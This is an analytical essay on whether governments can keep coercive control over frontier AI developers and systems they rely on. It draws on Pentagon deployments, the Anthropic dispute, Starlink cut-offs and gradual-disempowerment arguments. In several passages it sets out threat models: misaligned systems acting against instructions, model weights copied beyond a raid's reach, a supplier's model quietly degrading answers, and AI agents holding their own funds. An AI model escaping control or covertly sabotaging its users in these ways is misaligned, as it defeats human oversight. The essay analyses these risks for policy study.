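# Whether states can keep coercive control over advanced AI they depend on

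## What coercive control and dependence mean

Governments claim final authority over the use of force inside their borders, and the public expects them to use that authority, if necessary, against companies that build dangerous technology. Governments are also customers of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A state's enforcement apparatus is the armies, intelligence services, police, courts and offices that find breaches of its rules and act on them. This apparatus increasingly relies on models from frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) that train the most capable AI at a given time. If a developer breaks the law, or one of its models starts acting against instructions, the officials who have to respond may need that developer's models to do their jobs.

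Coercive control is the ability to make a party stop or comply, or to replace it, even when it resists. If a company opens its files because it wants next year's contract, it has cooperated, but this doesn't establish whether the government could have forced it to. Writers disagree about how much of this ability survives once a state relies on what it is supposed to compel. Some expect states to stay in control. Others expect power to shift to suppliers, the AI systems themselves, or the few people who command those systems. Still others think careful design could keep control with whoever the law gives it to.

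### Weber's monopoly on legitimate force

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber's 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, which defined the state as the community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a given territory. Weber meant a monopoly on the right to use force, though people often quote it as a monopoly on force itself, which he knew robbers and rebels also use. Other people and institutions hold that right only as far as the state permits, so a state licenses force as well as using it. The standard example is self-defence, which LibreTexts' *Authority and Legitimate Violence* describes as a right of civilians to use violence, even deadly violence, to protect their own lives or the lives of others.

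Weber added that force is the means specific to the state, though not its normal or only one. A regulator who works through permits and fines still relies on force, because the state can eventually seize the property of a firm that does not pay.

Two smaller parts of the definition, success and territory, matter a good deal for AI. Success matters because a parliament can keep every legal right to shut down a data centre and yet be unable to bear the consequences of doing so. Territory matters because a supplier may be based in a different country from the government that uses its product.

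On this reading, a government that lets a contractor's software help pick military targets has not given up its monopoly, because it licensed the arrangement, but it may no longer be able to revoke that licence. Barrett-Taylor and Ford, in *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of “War as a Service”*, go further and argue that a state's claim to authority over violence becomes conditional once defence ministries rent their data, software and cloud computing. A ministry could dismiss a mercenary, they write, but it is much harder to remove a company whose platform supports everything from tax collection to warfare. Whether renting has that effect depends on what the contract covers and what alternatives the ministry has, and their essay does not measure either.

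### Policing developers, policing systems, policing through systems

A state can stand in three relations to AI, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another.

When a state polices AI developers, it can use its traditional tools (warrants, fines, arrests and bans on sales) because the developers are companies, with directors, bank accounts and registered addresses.

When a state polices AI systems, its target is software. The software may be an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or using the internet. It may also be misaligned, pursuing aims that neither its makers nor its users intended, even if the company that built it cooperates fully with the authorities. Officials cannot use prison to control software, so they have to find out where it runs and what it has access to, then cut that access and delete or retrain the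 copies.

A state that polices through AI systems can target anyone, including people who have never used AI themselves. The systems might fail, refuse orders, or work for someone other than the officer in charge. Rulers have always had a similar worry about soldiers, who obey only while obeying serves them better than refusing.

A government could have complete control over an AI developer and still be unable to tell whether the developer's model is hiding something. The difficulty is greatest when the government depends on a company it is also trying to control, as when investigators use a company's model to investigate that company.

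### Four abilities

To have coercive control, a state needs to be able to detect a breach, stop the activity, punish those responsible, and replace whatever it has stopped. Control is easier to judge by assessing each of these abilities separately.

Suppose a town's only water company is poisoning the river. Inspectors can detect the pollution by sampling the water, and a court can punish the directors with fines or jail. But the town cannot close the waterworks to stop the pollution without cutting off its own water, and it cannot replace the company because nobody else has pipes. Even if the law lets the mayor order a closure, the directors can work out that the mayor will not do it.

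Replacement is on the list because, without it, a state can order a stop and then be the one that suffers. Detection is the first of these abilities that AI becomes part of. In *AI and Expertise*, a CIA analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence work as decision-makers handing over their senses, and the job of interpreting what those senses gather, to a specialist service. If that service hands part of the job to a model, the government relies partly on the model for what it sees.

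Detection can also be weak for administrative reasons, such as unfilled posts and unfinished work. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, found that the Pentagon unit in charge of responsible AI use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 actions in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished that April, according to UA.News' *GAO*. Hiring would fix much of that, but money does less for a state that has no alternative to the AI it depends on.

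### Dependence as cost and time

A state's dependence on a supplier or system is what the state would lose, and for how long, if that supplier or system became unavailable. The number of users doesn't measure either the loss or its duration. For example, a clerk who asks a chatbot for slides every morning counts as a user but would lose only about an hour a week without it.

Some figures indicate how much losing an AI system would slow work. In November 2026, the leader of a Pentagon team said that an AI agent the team had built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Without the agent, the same people would need nearly seven times as long. He was describing his own team's product, so the ratio probably overstates the time saved.

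Time is easier to document. The Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026 that it would add OpenAI's ChatGPT to its internal AI platform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that staff got it on 31 August, after months of security testing. This took 29 weeks even though the supplier was willing and the product was finished. Security approval for new software can take up to 18 months, according to remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

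Dependence deepens when the old way of working disappears. Stanley said that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command platform, had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Dependence shrinks when a second supplier is already in place. Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role* recounts that OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified Pentagon networks after the department's talks with Anthropic over terms of use collapsed.

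### The test: independent enforcement capacity

Independent enforcement capacity is the part of a state's enforcement capacity that the party being policed cannot switch off, degrade or turn to its own use. How much a state has depends on whom it is policing. A police force with plenty of it against burglars can have almost none against the company that supplies its software.

A state can also depend on a supplier for a system it owns. A Marine Corps message describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Owning a system removes the supplier's legal right to withdraw it, but if only the supplier's engineers can keep it running, they can still let it stop.

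An invented example shows how the test works. A police force does 100 units of work a week, and a share *s* of that work runs on one supplier's model. The model makes staff *r* times as fast. If it goes, the staff who used it carry on by hand at their old speed, and the force keeps

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*r*

of its capacity. Take *r* as 100/15, the ratio from the Army's cyber workflow, and 29 weeks as the time needed to bring in another supplier. Suppose also that a serious case against the supplier would take 30 units a week.

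| | 20% of work on the model | 90% of work on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Units left on the first day | 80 | 10 |
| Units left once staff work by hand | 83 | 23.5 |
| Units left for all other crime during the case | 53 | none (6.5 short of the case itself) |
| Full weeks of work lost in 29 weeks | about 5 | about 22 |

Both forces can use all 100 units against an ordinary criminal. Against the supplier, the force that relies on the model for 20% of its work can bring its case and still police the town, but the force that relies on it for 90% cannot bring the case even if it stops all its other work.

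The supplier could leave the model running and read the detectives' queries, or let the model's answers get worse on one case file. That could harm the force more than an outage, because the force would notice an outage.

If the model is the target instead and the supplier sides with the police, the supplier can hand over its logs and perhaps offer an older model to fill the gap, which helps a lot. But the police now have to turn off their own tool, and until they do, they can't trust anything it produces about its own conduct. Without a stand-in model, the numbers in the table stay the same, and the police chief has to choose to accept them.

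The arithmetic overstates what both forces could do without the model. It assumes that staff still remember how to work by hand, which gets less true every year. It also assumes that the model does the same share of every kind of work. If the 20% included all examination of phones and computers, the force would keep 80 units but be unable to detect a crime by a software company.

### How much of the state runs on AI now

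No government has published a figure like the 20% or 90% in that example. Officials mostly publish counts of users and projects, and the US military publishes the most.

Its general platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and ChatGPT. On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later Stanley said that up to 2 million people used it each week (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). The number of weekly users cannot exceed the number who have ever used the platform, so either Mazol's figure was out of date or the two men were counting different things. Both said the department had about 80,000 AI users before the platform existed.

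Much of this is office work. Early users praised the platform for memos, slides and award paperwork, and some doubted that it did more, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Staff have also built 100,000 agents on it. The department plans to extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

Maven, which combines drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports for commanders, is used much closer to the fighting. According to officials cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) notes that the service has already replaced its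 manual situation reports with a Maven application.

(US documents from late 2026 may call all of this "super intelligence". An executive order changed the official term, and under the Marine Corps' guidance the new one covers the same technologies as the old, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).)

The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to its deputy director, Michael Ellis. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* reports that the agency plans AI "coworkers" that will draft and edit but not "do the thinking" for analysts. The FBI, which also does police work, lists 139 uses of AI, and an internal board reviews the risk of each, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. Neither count measures dependence, because a project can be a pilot with four users or a tool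 the whole agency relies on.

Evidence from civil administration is even more limited. The White House task force for the 2026 football World Cup used an agent that cut a reporting job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to the Pentagon team that also built the Army's cyber agent. This was one tool in a temporary office, and it doesn't show how much of a tax authority's or benefits agency's work would stop without AI.

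Business Standard reports that Ukraine has access to OpenAI tools that look for weaknesses in software, and that the company has supported cyber-defence work in France, Germany and Poland. It gives no figures for use. Weber's word "territory" matters for these governments because OpenAI is based in the United States. Kyiv can stop using the company's model, but it has little means of punishing the company.

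Nearly all of these uses are advisory. The software sorts, drafts or recommends, and a person decides. But *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated engagement modes, which use force without a person's decision. Some of these modes are decades older than ChatGPT and need nothing from a frontier developer. The article also argues that AI works best in orderly institutions with plentiful data and worst in the confusion of combat. The pattern on GenAI.mil is consistent with that argument. Maven is less consistent with it, though targeting is more like office work than most parts of war are.

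An AI system can be called "advisory" because a person signs the order, even if that person could do little of the work alone. Terrill reports officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran war, or about one every three minutes. If the staff lost the system, they would still have the authority to choose targets, but they would choose far fewer.

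## The view that states keep the upper hand

Several writers expect a state to win any open conflict with a company it relies on, because the police can arrest the company's people and seize its buildings and money. They think the state's dependence would make the conflict more damaging but wouldn't change the outcome.

### The argument from force

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made this case in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its Claude models. He calls international law fake because nobody can enforce it on a state that resists. He thinks relations between states rest on the ability to coerce, and so do a company's relations with its government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson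 takes the comparison literally and argues that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He concludes that a company that expects its product to be that powerful can either accept a subordinate position or wait for the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive.

Thompson also sympathizes with a democratic version of the argument, which he quotes from Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Luckey holds that elected leaders rather than corporate executives should decide how the military operates. But Thompson says his own point is more brutal: "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it."

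The blogger Noah Smith reached the same conclusion about a week after the break, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He treats the dispute as a struggle between the nation-state and the corporation. He argues that a state must hold a monopoly on force, because a state that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or keep the public safe. He gives this as the reason Americans may own guns but not tanks with working main guns. Because AI developers expect their systems to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, Smith thinks the developers must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

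Weber's state has the right to license force, and Smith's must also be able to defeat anyone who uses force without a licence.

Both essays are better at showing what a government would want than what it could do. Smith predicts that states will *try* to seize frontier AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. But he also writes that if a company developed such AI before the state seized it, and kept command of its systems, the US government would become a "legacy organization" under a handful of corporate warlords. So his argument favours the state only if it acts in time. Thompson's argument has the same condition, since he notes that today's models do not yet rival the US military. Neither writer works out what the armed forces would lose by destroying a supplier. Thompson expects another company's models to take Claude's place, which is reasonable while several companies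 sell similar products.

Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Smith quotes at length, objects to how the Pentagon used its power. He agrees that private firms probably should not set policy limits for the military, but says the rational response was to cancel the contract. He argues that the Pentagon, by threatening the company's existence, showed every investor in America that the government would destroy any business that refused its terms. If Ball is right, a state that wins this way may find fewer companies willing to supply it next time.

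### Levers over people, money and buildings

Arrest is the state's most direct means of coercion. A court can jail a director who defies an order, and officers with a warrant can occupy an office or carry away servers. Thompson's option of "removing" Amodei could mean arresting him or only forcing him to resign. Seizure works well for stopping an activity, but a government that wants the activity to continue under new management also needs engineers who know the systems, and they can resign.

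Contracts and capital work more slowly. A government can stop buying, but government is not the primary customer for technology companies, as Thompson noted in a follow-up listed in Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*. Pressure on a company's suppliers can do far more damage. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts. He also told every military contractor to end all commercial activity with the company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google host Anthropic's models and hold Pentagon contracts, so full compliance could have ruined Anthropic. Thompson thought the order went beyond the law, which covers only work under government contracts. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and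 Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The company thus prevailed at least once in an open conflict with the government, but it relied on the state's own courts to do so.

Frontier models run in data centres too large to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November the biggest, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee could draw 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks such sites through satellite images and permit records, which any government could also do. The sites are also becoming more conspicuous, since the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some developers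 use sites that other companies own. SpaceXAI (also called xAI) owns Colossus 1, for example, but Epoch AI names Anthropic as its user, so a government could stop Anthropic's work there through an order to SpaceXAI.

Texas provides a small example of how a government can use electricity and licences to hold back data centres. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to join the state's grid and said no project could move forward until it was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, was considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centres. The same day, ERCOT stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more,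 according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt data centre permits, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting With State Agency* (2026).

The audit delayed projects, but it also gave Texas information about them. Abbott's order required every project to disclose who owned and controlled it, and 93% of companies had answered the information request by 5 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, including at least one for a $24 billion SpaceX project. But as of 28 November, nearly four months after the grid pause began, the National Law Review had found no sign that ERCOT had lifted it.

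This was an easy case for the state. The companies wanted something from Texas and had little to gain by defying it. Many of the projects may have existed only as requests in the queue, and the chair of the utility commission had said in June that much of the requested load would not come. The pause applied to new connections, so it did not switch off Abilene. Texas risked future investment, but it did not have to give up a service its own offices were using.

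Turning off a running site would be a harder test. Texas has some of the legal powers it would need. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires loads of 75 MW or more to make disclosures and to cut consumption when the grid requires it, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Using that requirement to punish a developer would probably take a new law. The state's power to cut off electricity may also weaken as sites leave the grid. Developers of the largest proposed AI campuses plan to generate their own power off the grid, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Abbott wants legislation that encourages data centres to supply their own power, which would help to protect households but leave the grid operator with less to switch off. A private power station still needs fuel and an air permit, so the state would keep some slower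 ways to close it.

Withholding chips is the slowest way for a state to exert control because existing machines keep running, but it does stop a developer from expanding. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and Thompson assumes that Hegseth's order would have covered Nvidia, the leading designer. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). That is consistent with US export restrictions having held China back, though one site can't prove it. It also shows that a determined country can build AI data centres without American chips. Thompson opposes the restrictions because if China cannot buy from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, it has less to lose by destroying TSMC's factories.

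### Lindsay's argument that armies still run on people

Those levers all act on companies. Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar at Georgia Tech and former US Navy intelligence officer, focuses on the armed forces. He argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that relying on AI makes military organisations "more reliant on people, not less".

His reasoning comes from economics. A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgment about what matters, and an action. AI makes prediction cheaper, and when something gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. A weather model can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet. In a headquarters, people have to decide what the model should predict, whether its data are sound, and what a target is worth. Enemies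 make this work harder by corrupting the data and moving the fight to places the model wasn't trained on.

Repair also takes people. Lindsay borrows an example from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas observed that military software became reliable only through changes made in the field, and that the armed forces sometimes flew programmers to ships by helicopter to make them.

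Lindsay restated the argument in March 2026, in an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished. US forces had just used Claude and Maven to help choose targets in Iran. He argues that the software would have been of little use without decades of work on gathering intelligence, choosing targets and assessing damage. "Commanders still command", he writes. If he is right, a supplier that withdraws its model takes away one part of a large organisation, and the state still controls the rest.

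But the skilled people an army relies on may work for someone else, as Maven's contractors did. On Lindsay's argument, a supplier that employs them could withdraw both the model and the staff who keep it working. The argument therefore supports the view that states keep control only if enough of the skilled people are soldiers or officials.

People can also gradually stop exercising judgment while remaining in the job that requires it. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Lindsay replies that excessive trust in machines is an old problem. In the Vietnam War, decoys often fooled Igloo White, a computerised system for directing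 air strikes, and in 1988 a US cruiser with advanced automation shot down an Iranian airliner. He thinks an organisation's rules matter more than its software, and he expects lax Israeli rules of engagement to explain more civilian deaths in Gaza than trust in AI does. This is plausible for armed forces that train people to check, but control then depends on continued training and on giving staff enough time to disagree.

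His original article is also somewhat dated. It describes AI as a tool for filling in missing information, but AI agents now carry out long tasks, including some of the software repair that he assigns to people. This weakens his point about labour more than his point about judgment.

Lindsay expects AI to strengthen governments' control over their citizens considerably. Censorship, surveillance and internal security offer plentiful data, and in an authoritarian state there is agreement about the goal, so he calls AI "great news for authoritarians". But citizens do not supply the AI system, and the same government could be weak against the company that does.

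### Copies, open models and foreign servers

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If someone steals a copy, or a misaligned system copies itself to other machines, a police raid on the developer's offices would not remove that copy.

Defenders of state control can answer that a copy still needs hardware. It also falls behind. If the largest site keeps doubling its capacity every seven months, it will have nearly 11 times as much in two years, and the state can use newer models against an old one. But this reply is weakened by the fact that running a model takes much less computing than training one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives Colossus 2 a capacity equal to 1.4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The site draws 946 MW, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts per chip. A thousand such chips, plenty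 to run a copy, would need about 0.7 MW, less than a hundredth of the load at which the Texas rules begin. A government could find an effort to train a rival frontier model much more easily than it could find the copy.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them, and a government often has no company left to compel. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says that an open model behind the frontier can come close to it within a few quarters. A government that forced a developer to withdraw a dangerous model might therefore gain less than a year before an open model came close to matching it.

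One reply is that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse, as Truth on the Market argues. A state can regulate those firms, but this doesn't cover people who run a model on their own machines. Another reply comes from Thompson, who favours open models and says that the best defence against AI will be more AI. He may be right, but a state that follows his advice becomes more dependent on the AI it defends itself with.

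Although a published model cannot be recalled, open models also give the state a backup. An agency, such as a police force, that runs one on its own computers has a system that no supplier can withdraw. The model may be slightly worse, but it adds to the agency's independent enforcement capacity.

Being able to see a foreign data centre is of limited use to a state. Anyone can buy satellite pictures of the data centres at Horinger, but no American or European court can send officers there. Defenders of this view can point to chip restrictions, trade pressure and, at the extreme, bombing. But Thompson's own reasoning implies a limit on bombing, since he writes that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. Force works on a foreign data centre only if its host is too weak to retaliate or chooses to cooperate.

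### When the officers need the system

This leaves open what happens when the officers sent to seize an AI system depend on it themselves. The police force in the earlier example, which does 90% of its work on one supplier's model, could have every legal power listed here and still be unable to carry a case through.

The defenders' best answer is that the state can take over the data centre with the machines running, or order the company to keep supplying, so it doesn't have to switch anything off. The Pentagon threatened something similar when it raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic remove its safeguards. Amodei called this inconsistent with the supply-chain designation, because the threat treated Claude as essential and the designation treated it as a danger, but a state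 that depends on its supplier may well believe both.

Compelled supply is good enough against a company whose model works properly. It depends on engineers doing their jobs under orders, but officials can watch them and offer them good pay. It fails against a misaligned model because whoever runs the data centre has the same faulty model. Thompson's replacement supplier helps if its model does not share the fault.

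### States that host no frontier developer

Thompson and Smith write about the United States, which has jurisdiction over the developers, many of the largest data centres and the leading chip designer. Few governments have anything comparable. North America accounts for 80% of the power planned in the 2025 proposals for giant data centres that Uptime Intelligence tracks. Most other states can ban a product, fine a local subsidiary or stop their own offices from buying, but they cannot arrest a chief executive who stays abroad or cut off the electricity to the servers.

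These states would not regain control if Washington prevailed over an American developer. Smith warns that corporate warlords with superintelligent systems would make every government on Earth subordinate to them. By the same logic, if the US government seized those systems, every other government would be subordinate to it. Running open models at home would protect a smaller state's offices from being cut off, but it would give that state no power over the companies or governments that control the most capable systems.

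## The view that dependence moves power to suppliers and to AI systems

Arrests and seizures work against a supplier only while the state can bear to lose what the supplier provides. Some writers think governments are gradually giving up their ability to do without suppliers, and that power over the use of force is moving to the companies and AI systems they depend on. A company's owners can choose to withhold a service. With AI systems, these writers expect governments to lose control even if every company obeys the law. The evidence for the claim about companies is much stronger, because suppliers have already cut off armies in wartime.

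### Renting the means of force

Matthew Ford, who studies war at the Swedish Defence University, and Rupert Barrett-Taylor of the Alan Turing Institute argue that dependence moves power to the companies that supply armies. They call the new arrangement "War as a Service", after software that customers rent by subscription while the seller hosts and updates it. Armies used to specify, buy and own their weapons, so they still had them if the maker changed its mind. An army with a subscription has a capability only as long as the seller provides it.

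Barrett-Taylor and Ford describe a modern military system as a stack of layers, from cables and data centres up to cloud servers, software and the application on a soldier's screen. Different companies own these layers, under different contracts. The soldier may be fighting in one country with software that runs on servers in another and belongs to a company in a third. A company at any layer can stop the system by letting a licence lapse or refusing to recognise a user, and an expired domain name can stop it by accident. So a state that wants to fight needs the continued cooperation of several companies, and Barrett-Taylor and Ford think it has apparently consented to this.

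They accept that commercial infrastructure can make military systems more reliable, which is a good reason to rent it. They write less about how long a state would need to find another supplier, and recent cut-offs suggest this varies enormously.

### Suppliers that cut states off

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops advancing towards Kherson relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to fly drones and aim artillery. Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage in the area, according to a Reuters investigation that appeared as The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One of Reuters' sources dated this to 30 September, and two others said it was around then. Drones went dark, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops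 at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later took both Beryslav and Kherson anyway. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error. (A better-known story, that Musk switched off coverage in Crimea, is a separate matter. Musk says there was no coverage there and that he refused a request to provide it, and the biographer who told the story has conceded that his account was flawed.)

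The troops could not tell whether they were facing a technical fault, sabotage or a decision to cut service. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon, whose staff had helped to arrange the Starlink service, and got few explanations. The United States at least had jurisdiction over SpaceX, while Ukraine had none. Ukraine kept using Starlink and had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025.

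Microsoft's action against Unit 8200, an intelligence unit of Israel's defence ministry, did much less damage. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for the unit, explaining that it does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the unit had apparently moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the *Guardian* article, about seven weeks before Microsoft disabled the services. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's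 cloud instead.

Lawfare describes such private "kill switches" as a new practical ability to regulate state surveillance. That ability is limited if the company does not know what its customer is doing. Smith said that Microsoft had not looked at the unit's data, and that *The Guardian* had sources with information the company could not get. Microsoft also kept its other work for the ministry and, according to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, imposed no further sanctions on the Israeli military as a whole. Israeli defence units have since moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, according to daily.dev's *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a summary of a report in the newspaper *Globes*. Unlike Microsoft, those companies have a special agreement with the Israeli government.

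In February 2026, at Kyiv's request, SpaceX disconnected every Starlink terminal in Ukraine that was not on an approved list, cutting off Russian troops who had been using smuggled terminals in occupied areas. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) dates this to 1 February, while OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, gives 5 February. A Ukrainian drone operator told the BBC that the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack, and a NATO official cited by Hancock (2026), in *Ukraine Advances in Zaporizhzhia After Russian Troops Lose Starlink Access*, said Ukraine had gained ground since. Other Ukrainian soldiers noticed little difference or thought the weather might explain the change. Russian units fell back on cables and radio, which made it easier for the Ukrainians to understand what they were doing. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink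 and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems".

Kolomychenko also describes a case closer to policing a supplier. On 10 February, Russia's internet censor began to slow down Telegram, a messaging app outside the Kremlin's control. But Russian units were using Telegram to send coordinates and warn one another of drones. After the military lobbied them, the authorities agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone so that troops had time to move to MAX, an app that the state promotes. Telegram did not need to make a threat, because the state held back part of its enforcement to avoid harming its own soldiers.

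Even the United States has faced a supplier's threat to withdraw a service it depends on. During a public quarrel in 2025, President Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk retracted the threat, but Reuters reported that NASA's lawyers had already had to consider whether it counted as notice that he was ending the contract. SpaceX had about $22 billion in US government contracts at the time, so each side could seriously harm the other.

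The harm in these cases depended mostly on how quickly the customer could switch suppliers. Unit 8200 had weeks to move to a rival cloud, while the troops near Beryslav needed a connection that day. The customers cut off were all foreign, so none of the companies defeated its own government. Only Microsoft's action involved AI services, so the cases support Ford's argument better for satellites and storage than for frontier models. It is reasonable to expect the same of models, though, because most users reach them through a supplier's servers.

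### How control could pass to the systems

Switching suppliers does not help if the danger comes from something every supplier sells. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. The paper uses "disempowerment" to mean that people can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes.

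Kulveit and colleagues begin their chapter on states by asking why governments serve people at all. Elections are part of the answer, but they think a state's need for its citizens may matter more. A state that needs skilled workers pays for schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. They point to oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much and tend to be less responsive to their citizens' demands.

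AI could remove a government's need for people in the economy, the security forces and the legal system. If AI does most of the work, most tax revenue will come from AI rather than from people's wages, and the government will have less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Police and soldiers limit what a government can do, since they can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. Automated forces would remove that limit, and AI surveillance could let the government find and stop a protest before it grew. Officials and judges apply the law with some discretion. If AI systems draft and interpret the law instead, it may become so complicated that people cannot use it without AI.

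Governments would have reasons to accept each of these changes. A country that keeps people in jobs that AI does better may fall behind its rivals. AI administration could be cheaper and run around the clock. An AI system under proper control does not take bribes, build a power base or disobey on grounds of conscience, which would appeal to rulers who want obedience.

That last attraction exposes a gap in the argument, because a president whose forces cannot refuse orders has more coercive control than before, at least for a while. The comparison with oil has the same problem. Governments funded by oil may need their citizens less, but they still control the oil, and several nationalised it. By that reasoning, a government could take over the data centres and become very secure.

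Kulveit and colleagues' argument that the systems would gain power at the ruler's expense also requires that the people in charge stop understanding what they are in charge of. In their account, politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Oversight boards continue to meet, but need more AI to review the AI. The government then loses much of its ability to detect a problem, since it sees mainly what the systems report.

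A state may also be unable to afford to stop the AI systems it depends on. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxing AI-run businesses and finds a dangerous fault in the models they use. If it shuts the models down, it loses 60% of the money that pays its police and soldiers when it needs them most. Replacing the models with people would also be slow if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people stop learning skills they think AI will take over.

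Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, reaches a similar conclusion from legal theory. Law divides conduct into legal and illegal and punishes the illegal part. An AI system is not a legal person and punishment does not deter it, so Veitch argues that its conduct is neither legal nor illegal. He thinks authoritarian states are just as exposed to this problem as democracies. This is compatible with Lindsay's view that AI helps authoritarians control their citizens, since Veitch is writing about control over the software.

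Veitch's argument proves less than he wants it to, because courts already deal with things they cannot punish. If a dog bites someone, a court can order the owner to pay and have the dog put down. The law does have difficulty when nobody can find an AI system's owner or when the owner cannot stop the system. Veitch gives the example of AI agents that hold their own money and computing power and run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept on many computers.

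### Whether a system needs aims of its own

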